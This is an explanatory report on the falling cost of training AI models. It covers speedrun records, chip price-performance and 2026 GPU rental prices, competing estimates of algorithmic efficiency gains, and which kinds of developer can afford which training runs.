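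Gains from repeating text less are also easy to mistake for gains from better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy's 2024 run used fresh text throughout. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently just by collecting more text of the same kind and training on it once. He estimates the efficiency gain from text quality alone at two to four times.

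Some of the new model's parameters take almost no computation to use. Karpathy added about 150 million of them in tables where the model looks up the entry for each token. The rule of six counts these parameters as if each took part in a multiplication, so it overstates the computation for models of this kind.

### Progress on unchanged chips

The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the hardware fixed, whereas in the GPT-2 series it changed along with everything else. Contestants start from the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and use eight H100s to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 4% on average (as a geometric mean).

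In April, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the competition's first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. At $3 per GPU-hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents.

METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from published papers or software accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented during the competition for 1.6. Many of the gains were simple. For example, one contributor saved 30% by switching to a newly released attention library. Inventions became more common later, once contestants had used up the published techniques.

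Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, and that running them faster contributed only a factor of 1.1. The starting program was already well optimised in 2024, so contestants had little to gain from better hardware utilisation.

These numbers can depend heavily on the starting point. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an 81-fold speed-up in pretraining a small model that makes predictions from tables of data, from 74.32 minutes to 0.92 on a single Nvidia L40S GPU. The number of synthetic training tables fell from 80,576 to 3,648, a factor of 22, and the time per table fell by a factor of about 3.7. But the baseline processed one table at a time and used 32-bit arithmetic throughout, both of which are slow on modern GPUs. Starting from a faster baseline would have produced a smaller speed-up for the same final result.

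### BERT, images and speech

For BERT, the fixed target is the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (Izsak, Berchansky and Levy, 2021) describes how to train a model in one day on eight GPUs with 12 GB of memory each, at an estimated cost of $50 to $100. The model was competitive with BERT-base, the smaller of Google's two original versions. The researchers used a larger network than BERT-base, because larger networks learn more from each example, and trained it on short passages of at most 128 tokens.

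Two years later, Portes, Trott and colleagues introduced MosaicBERT, which reached an average GLUE score of 79.6 after 1.13 hours on eight A100s, for about $20. They also trained a standard BERT on the same data and GPUs. It took 11.5 hours to reach its final score, while MosaicBERT reached that score in 4.6 hours, 2.5 times as fast. Since the chips and data were the same, the gain came from the model and the software. Among other changes, they used FlashAttention and stopped processing padding, the blank tokens that fill up short passages.

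The Izsak and MosaicBERT teams used different GPUs, priced them differently and stopped at different scores, so dividing Izsak's $50 to $100 by MosaicBERT's $20 does not give a rate of progress.

There are many cheap recipes for training image models, but fewer series of comparable results over time. In 2021 Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced DINO, an ancestor of DINOv3. They pretrained a small vision transformer (a transformer that takes image patches as its tokens) in three days on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,152 GPU-hours. A simple classifier using its features then correctly labelled 76.1% of test images on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

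He, Chen and colleagues found another saving the same year with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. The method hides 75% of each image and runs the main network only on the rest, leaving the reconstruction to a much smaller network. Training a large vision transformer this way for 1,600 passes through the images took 31 hours on 128 TPU v3 cores. MoCo v3, an earlier method that compares different views of an image, took 36 hours for 300 passes on the same hardware. The 128 cores make up 16 devices, so the 31-hour run would have cost about $4,000 at the price used for GPT-2.

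By 2026 a small vision transformer could be much cheaper to pretrain. Bootleg, a recent method, pretrains one in 52 H100-hours, which cost about $140 at October prices. DINO took about 22 times as many GPU-hours in 2021. That ratio would measure progress only if both models reached the same accuracy on the same test, and even then the newer chip would account for some of the difference.

In speech, the main saving has been in the number of GPUs a team needs at once. Meta trained the base version of its speech model HuBERT on 32 GPUs and the large version on 128. In 2023 William Chen and colleagues used eight GPUs to reproduce the base version with no loss of performance and a large version with similar performance. Using fewer GPUs does not by itself make a run cheaper, but it matters to a laboratory that owns one eight-GPU machine and cannot get 128 GPUs.

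### What a matching score can hide

Two models with the same score can differ in what they can do. Izsak's team trained their model only on short passages, and GLUE consists mostly of short passages too, so a good GLUE score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a long document.

CORE has a similar weakness. It mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, for which educational web pages are unusually good training data. Gundlach raises this problem for HellaSwag, which FineWeb-Edu may resemble more closely than GPT-2's training text did. A nanochat model could therefore equal GPT-2 on CORE and still be worse at predicting ordinary web text, such as the news stories and forum posts in GPT-2's training data. A fairer test would compare the two models on several kinds of text that neither developer optimised for.

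The length of text a model can process at once, called its context window, also affects the score. Vergnes's model scored 0.338 on CORE with a 1,024-token window. After more training with a 2,048-token window, which cost another $178, the score rose to 0.384. The extra stage used 14% more training text, but the longer window probably helped as well, because many CORE questions follow several worked examples.

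Scores also vary by chance from run to run. Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with three below GPT-2's 0.2565. The mean was 0.2571, which is 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, and the standard error was about 0.002, so that record is best read as a tie with GPT-2. The next record beat GPT-2 more securely, averaging 0.2690 over five runs, so the cost series does not depend on a lucky result.

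A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a model. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a system that cut the time to reach the required loss in the NanoGPT speedrun from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger speed-up than all the previous ones since the start of 2025 combined. The system retrieves information about n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens, and gives it to the network as hints about what comes next.

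The model that uses retrieved hints matches the older models at predicting web text, but it may not match them for other purposes. People pretrain language models mainly because a model that learns to predict text also learns grammar, facts and some reasoning, which later training can build on. If retrieved hints supply many of the easy predictions, the network may reach the same loss with less of this general learning. Comparing how well the two kinds of model adapt to new tasks would show whether this happens.

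A training run's compute total can also leave out compute used to curate its data. To build FineWeb-Edu, the AI company Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value. It then trained a small classifier on the ratings and used it to filter the rest of the web. By the rule of six, Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than 100,000 times as much as the first nanochat record. William Chen and colleagues similarly used labels from an existing speech recognition model in one of their HuBERT experiments, which let them skip the first round of pretraining.

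The $73 is still an accurate price for someone training a model today, because the dataset is free to download and Meta would have trained Llama anyway. But OpenAI could not have done the same run at that cost in 2019, however good its methods, because the larger model did not exist. Part of the fall in the cost of matching older models therefore comes from spending on frontier models.

### The cost of finding the recipe

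A $40 run also depends on months of work by other people. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors in July 2026 and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The estimate is very rough, though a separate analysis of recent contributions gave a similar figure.

Between January 2025 and March 2026, the speedrun record fell from 204 seconds to about 86. That is equivalent to 86 successive cuts of 1%, or roughly $200,000 of labour by METR's estimate. The saving on each run is only about 80 cents, so the work is worthwhile only if the ideas carry over to larger runs or if people do it for fun.

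AI agents now do some of this work. The last two nanochat records came from an agent that tested changes on a 12-layer model, which takes about five minutes to train. The changes also worked on the 24-layer model. According to programmerraja, the agent was Anthropic's Claude, and its first round of research lasted about two days.

Searching this way can use a lot of computation. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps in another version of the speedrun. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 H200-hours, and the record fell from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $3 an hour, this 2% improvement would have cost $42,000, although the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

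METR also gave agents the speedrun as it stood in March 2026 and compared their progress with what people would have achieved for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but they were better value than human contributors only for budgets up to about $3,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, and METR thinks a better setup could reduce this considerably.

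Cheap training recipes help with expensive models only to the extent that their ideas still work at a larger scale. Muon did, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models, adopted it. Other ideas suit only one model size. Karpathy's original batch size suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model trained faster with batches twice as large. Gundlach found that the speedrun's techniques helped almost as much at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million, but both sizes are tiny by current standards. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 230,000 times as much computation as the first nanochat record, and a team cannot cheaply test a recipe at that scale.

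## Does the fall come from chips, methods or data?

How fast the cost of matching an older model falls depends on how fast computation per dollar rises and how fast the computation needed for the same result falls. Researchers have measured the first rate fairly well up to the end of 2025. Their estimates of the second range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year, and they disagree about how much comes from better methods and how much from better data.

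### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, a little faster than the 2 to 2.5 years that Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024.

For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of all the AI chips sold by the total amount that buyers spent on them:

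price performance = Σ (peak speed × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The calculations cover 24 types of chip, with speeds adjusted for number precision and prices in 2025 dollars. Popular chips count for more, so average performance per dollar changes mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100's generation, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $48 billion on Blackwell GB200s and GB300s, and less than $1 billion on H100s and H200s. The GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100.

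Buyers who stayed with the same chip gained much less. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar spent on H100s bought about 15% more computation in 2025.

The estimate also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, not the speeds real training runs achieve. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, a price no outside customer could get. And it leaves out the cost of the rest of the server, which rose sharply in 2026.

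### Why rents rose in 2026

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, and rents went up in 2026, though sources differ on how much. CF Benchmarks (2026), which launched an H100 rental index in July, noted that the market had no widely established reference price.

The existing indexes measure different things. The research firm SemiAnalysis introduces an index of one-year rental contracts in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), based on a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies and customers. Ornn, a trading platform for computing, uses only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). A South Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), gives Ornn's prices for early September. A Chinese news item, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (钛媒体), reports the list-price increases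 that Nebius announced for 1 October.

| Price | Chip | Period | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 | $2.35 | 38% |
| Completed transactions (Ornn) | H100 | August to September 2026 | $2.69 | $3.28 | 22% |
| List price (Nebius) | H100 | From 1 October 2026 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| List price (Nebius) | B200 | From 1 October 2026 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
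| List price (Nebius) | B300 | From 1 October 2026 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

The increases come from different markets, so they cannot be added together. Short-term prices are also volatile. Ornn's H100 price moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days. The $2.74 transaction price that EconoTimes quoted in mid-October may reflect a fall since September or a different index.

Rental prices seem to have risen more for newer chips. In May, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that advertised prices for the newest chips had roughly doubled in a year, while those for the H100, H200 and A100 had barely moved. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, found a 38% rise for the H100. This may be because cloud companies seldom change their advertised prices, as SemiAnalysis explains. When demand grows, they sell out first and raise prices later, so contract prices show the change earlier.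 By late November, the implied rental price was $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

New chips can offer more performance per dollar even while rents rise, because Nvidia sets the purchase price, whereas rents depend on how many chip-hours customers want and how many are free. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to growing use of AI agents and image and video generators, and to AI companies repeatedly renewing their leases on old chips. Memory prices also rose four- to fivefold in a year. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters.

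By a rough calculation, GPU rents have moved far above hardware costs. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives median asking prices for new eight-GPU servers in 2026, which come to $40,555 per GPU for the H100 and $68,035 for the B300. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about $0.93 an hour for the H100 and $1.55 for the B300. The October rent for an H100 was three times this hardware cost, and the November rent for a B300 was seven times. Owners also pay for electricity, buildings and loans, but gaps this large suggest that scarcity sets the price.

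As a result, owners have kept much of the benefit of better chips. A B300 server costs 1.68 times as much to buy as an H100 server, but 2.1 times as much to rent at Nebius's new list prices. In Ornn's September prices, a B200 cost 1.48 times as much to rent as an H200. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that the B200 trained a small language model 1.55 times as fast, so a developer who switched to it would have got only about 5% more training per dollar. The H100 was probably better value than either, and SemiAnalysis says it can still offer the best performance per dollar for training.

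Purchase prices may have stopped falling too. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight H100s at about $250,000 in September 2024, while the 2026 median asking price for a new one is $324,438. The two machines may differ in other components, but an ageing product normally gets cheaper. Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, so it cannot show whether the 49% trend continued once server prices rose.

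### Two ways to estimate efficiency gains

The second rate is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, which reduces the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers express improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. If the gain is threefold each year, a result that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24 a year later and 10^24 the year after that.

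One way to estimate the gain is to choose a test score and record the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The annual gain is the slope of a line drawn through these models on a plot of compute, on a logarithmic scale, against release date. This method makes few assumptions, but often only a handful of models define each line.

The alternative is a statistical model that uses all the data at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, fitted this equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023:

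loss = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b × years)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. The first factor in each term shows how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The exponential factors let loss fall over time even when N and D stay the same, and their fitted sizes give the rate of progress. The compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months. This became the standard figure, but it covers only pretraining and runs only to 2023.

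Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the statistical approach to newer models. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training recipe. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used one recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain was

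e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no gain) to 50.

Aaron Scher used the first approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for every five points on the scale. The median line showed a gain of 16× a year. He then averaged the logarithmic slopes, weighting each line by how much he trusted it, and got 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

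Some of the lines are unreliable. The line for a score of 45 gives a gain of 30,000× a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used unusually high compute, the weighted mean fell to 44× a year but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the better summary.

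Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba support a high estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, training would become about 40 times more compute-efficient.

In a February 2026 evidence review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. He warned that his answer might change from day to day.

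| Estimate | What it covers | Central value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Rosetta Stone paper, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Matching earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 across score levels |
| Scher's overall judgement | Matching earlier models | 20 | 2 to 200 |
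| Anson Ho's overall judgement, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The range for the 2024 paper comes from a later recalculation with updated data, so it is wider than the one originally published.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher wants to know how quickly developers can catch up to a level that someone else has already reached. These developers can train on the earlier model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. The Rosetta Stone paper leaves out distilled models because it tries to measure the quality of training recipes. Scher thinks leaving them out is a mistake when studying how capabilities spread, because developers will normally use whatever models already exist. He is right about the cost of matching an old result, but the narrower measure is more useful for measuring progress at the frontier,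 where no stronger model exists to learn from.

The estimates also treat post-training differently. The 2024 paper does not account for it. Scher counts the improvement in scores from post-training but mostly leaves out its compute, which he believes was under 10% of pretraining compute for nearly all the models. He also uses each reasoning model's best score, although such a model may produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Some of the saving in training is therefore offset by the higher cost of running the model.

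Test scores can make progress look faster than it is. Developers now train for the kinds of task that appear in popular benchmarks, and the index Scher used includes tasks, such as using software tools, that nobody trained models for in 2023. Errors in the compute data also tend to make progress look faster. The method picks the model trained with the least compute at each score, so an underestimate can set the trend line, while an overestimate usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis found a 200-fold gain a year, mainly because a few models had wrong compute estimates.

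Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that all put the gain at a factor of three or four a year: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of falling AI prices. But the price study measures the cost of running models, which can fall even if the cost of training them does not.

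### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the equation in the 2024 paper assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and a developer's methods affect how much compute and data it chooses to use.

If we look only at data, the relationship becomes

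ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − g × years − β × (hidden quality)

and the rate of progress is g ÷ β. Suppose that developers with weaker methods make up for them with more data. Models with large datasets will then perform worse than their size suggests, and the fitted β will be too small. The analysis will conclude that data helps little and will credit the passage of time with improvements that really came from larger datasets.

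This may have happened on a large scale. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that the paper overstates the growth rate about ninefold. If this correction applied to the whole threefold annual gain, efficiency would have improved by only about 13% a year (3^(1/9) ≈ 1.13).

Whitfill describes this as a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since companies with the best methods may also have the largest datasets. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when better methods were paired with less data, and as 16.5% when they were paired with more.

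Anson Ho calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still believes in a gain of several times a year because different approaches support that estimate. But the objection applies to nearly every estimate that relies on models companies chose to build. The Rosetta Stone paper is less affected because it measures the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe, but it covers only three families. The best remedy is an experiment in which the researcher chooses which methods to combine with how much compute.

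### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find the improvements behind the 22,000-fold total gain that the 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They first trained a small transformer many times, swapping one modern component at a time for an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over an older type of network, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at this small scale stayed under 100-fold.

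The team then asked whether some improvements matter more in larger runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, using models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. LSTMs, the main type of language model before 2017, read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. As compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's.

A little algebra shows why this is so important. Suppose that the removable part of the loss is a × C^(−p) for the old method and b × C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is then

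gain = (a ÷ b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything new. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower loss, which took more compute to reach.

A second change also matters more in larger runs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference from published formulas, assuming that developers followed the first rule and then the second.

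Projected to a typical large run in 2023, of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains are:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The annual gain is a factor of about 2.1. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 paper's. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many small improvements, or errors in their projection could explain the difference.

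Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold gain comes from extending a line by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. A small error in the line's slope would change the result greatly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes a total of 21,400 from an earlier version of the paper, more than six times the current figure. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust than the total, because it held when the team varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. LSTMs might also have scaled better with as much tuning as transformers have received.

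The gains from other methods may also depend on scale. The current total includes a fixed 2x gain for mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Reinforcement learning also seems to work poorly on small models, though nobody has measured how its benefit changes with scale.

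These results show that the annual rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, with no improvement over time. Someone who wants to match a model from 2023 already uses a transformer and balances parameters and data, so further savings have to come from new methods, better data or distillation.

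### Better data and stronger teachers

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the later model's training recipe about a million times as efficient, yet both are transformers with many features in common. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that design changes account for so much. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select and rewrite text, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about.

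Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public dataset, from GPT-2 and web pages linked from Reddit to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered dataset. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. Whitfill's objection does not apply because the researchers chose the combinations and the amount of compute.

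Multiplying the two gains overstates their combined effect. Their product is 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions of both gave only a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold in total. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap between model components, so estimates that multiply separately measured improvements are likely to be too high.

The rate of 1.57 is close to the one suggested by the GPT-2 series, where the number of operations fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. Both results come from small training runs, the more recent of which used about 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP, and both exclude most changes in post-training. Together they make it doubtful that the cost of matching small models from 2019 has fallen by a factor of three each year through efficiency alone.

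Data quality may matter less for large models. Poor text takes up room in a small model that more useful text could fill, but a large model has room for both. Filtering too strictly may also force the developer to repeat the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows and eventually disappears. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, which found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the best new one had a claimed gain of 10.

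How well a dataset does also depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older Reddit-linked pages. Patel and Han think this is because their tests consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or legal knowledge might well have reversed the order.

Distillation can produce much larger savings than filtering. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's BERT that kept 97% of its performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it helps much less when a developer is trying to surpass the best model available to copy.

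Distillation may explain why Scher's estimates are so high, but the evidence is mixed. Companies rarely disclose whether they distilled a model, so researchers cannot cleanly separate distilled models from the rest. When the Rosetta Stone paper tracked the cheapest model at each capability level, the median gain was about 10× a year, and including distilled models made little difference. Either distillation matters less than it seems to, or many of the models counted as undistilled also learned from stronger ones.

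Better data and gains that grow with scale probably both contributed. Gains that grow with scale fit the period from 2012 to 2023, when developers adopted transformers and greatly increased compute. Data and post-training fit the recent past better. Anson Ho points out that models improved a great deal in the year before his review, although training compute grew little.

### Combining the rates

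For someone who buys new chips, the annual fall in the cost of matching an earlier result is roughly

fall in cost = growth in price performance × efficiency gain

If chips improve at Epoch AI's trend and efficiency at the 2024 paper's rate, the cost of matching an earlier model falls 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year. With Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency, it falls 1.5 × 10 = 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for about 27% of the first fall and 15% of the second. If efficiency improves only 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small runs, the cost falls about 2.4-fold and chips account for nearly half of the fall.

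Renters do worse in a year when prices rise. With the 38% increase in one-year H100 contracts, a dollar buys only 0.72 times as much computation as before. The table applies both cases to a training run that costs $21 million today, the estimate for 10^25 FLOP on H100s at $3 an hour:

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost of the same result after a year if price performance grows 1.5-fold | Cost after a year if rents rise 38% |
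|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | $8.9 million | $18.5 million |
| 3 | $4.7 million | $9.7 million |
| 10 | $1.4 million | $2.9 million |

The higher rates are a poor basis for long projections. At 4.5-fold a year, the cost of matching GPT-2 would have fallen about 37,000-fold over seven years, but the measured fall was about 590-fold. GPT-2 is small and may have gained less than larger models from improvements that grow with scale. A fall of 4.5-fold or more in the first year is more plausible for a large model that is only a year or two old, when stronger models are available to learn from.

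Rising rents also affect developers unequally. A laboratory that bought its GPUs in 2024 pays no more for them in 2026, so it keeps all the savings from better methods and data, while a start-up that rents by the month loses part of those savings to higher rents.

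## Who can train which models now, and are small developers catching up?

An individual can now pretrain a small language model for less than $100, while the largest training runs cost more than a million times as much. Universities, non-profits and most AI companies fall in between. Cheaper training helps all developers, including the leaders, so it does not automatically help small developers catch up.

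### One run for each kind of developer

The costs in this table all assume $3 per GPU-hour and cover only the chip time of the run itself.

| Developer | Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | First nanochat record, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 24 | $73 |
| University group | Pythia-1B, repeated on H100s | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1,300 (estimate) | $4,000 |
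| Non-profit | Olmo 3 32B, main pretraining phase, 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 977,000 | $2.9 million |
| Well-funded company | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.788 million | $8.4 million |
| Frontier developer | OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 46 million (estimate) | $140 million |

The compute totals for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI, which marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. The GPU-hour estimates assume H100s at 40% utilisation. Some frontier runs may cost far more. Epoch AI's total for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $1 billion by the same method.

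Pythia-1B represents a university project here because four A100s, a typical academic allocation, could train it in 30 to 44 days. The next step up, to Olmo 3, is by far the largest. Olmo 3 took about 550 times as much computation as Pythia-1B, while DeepSeek-V3 took only three times as much as Olmo 3. A few universities own enough chips to train a model like Olmo 3. Texas A&M's 760-GPU system could complete its main pretraining phase in about 54 days if nobody else used the system.

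DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek priced its 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each, which gives the $5.576 million figure that Casper and colleagues criticised as incomplete. Epoch AI's compute total implies that the chips averaged about a third of their 16-bit peak speed, so the reported hours are believable.

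Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. Llama had come out only five months earlier, and if efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of just 1.6 in that time. But Llama used an unusually large amount of compute for its scores, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency gain.

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Newer open-weight models have not needed much more compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, which would cost $12 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

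### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the effect of cheaper training with two functions:

compute = f_h(investment)

performance = f_a(compute) = f_a(f_h(investment))

The first function, f_h, is hardware price performance, which turns dollars into operations. The second, f_a, is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance, such as a low loss. Both improve over time.

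Suppose $10 million buys performance p this year. Next year both functions will be better, so $10 million will buy more than p, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Since spending more always buys more performance, a smaller sum will then be enough to reach p, which is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

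Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual, but without numbers, some of which can be taken from the ladder above. Suppose a frontier developer spends $140 million on each run, a non-profit $3 million and a university group $4,000. Suppose also that a new capability would cost $630 million today and that this cost falls 4.5-fold a year, the lower of the two main estimates for developers who buy new chips.

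| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $630 million | Nobody |
| 1 | $140 million | Frontier developer |
| 3 | $6.9 million | Frontier developer |
| 4 | $1.5 million | Frontier developer and non-profit |
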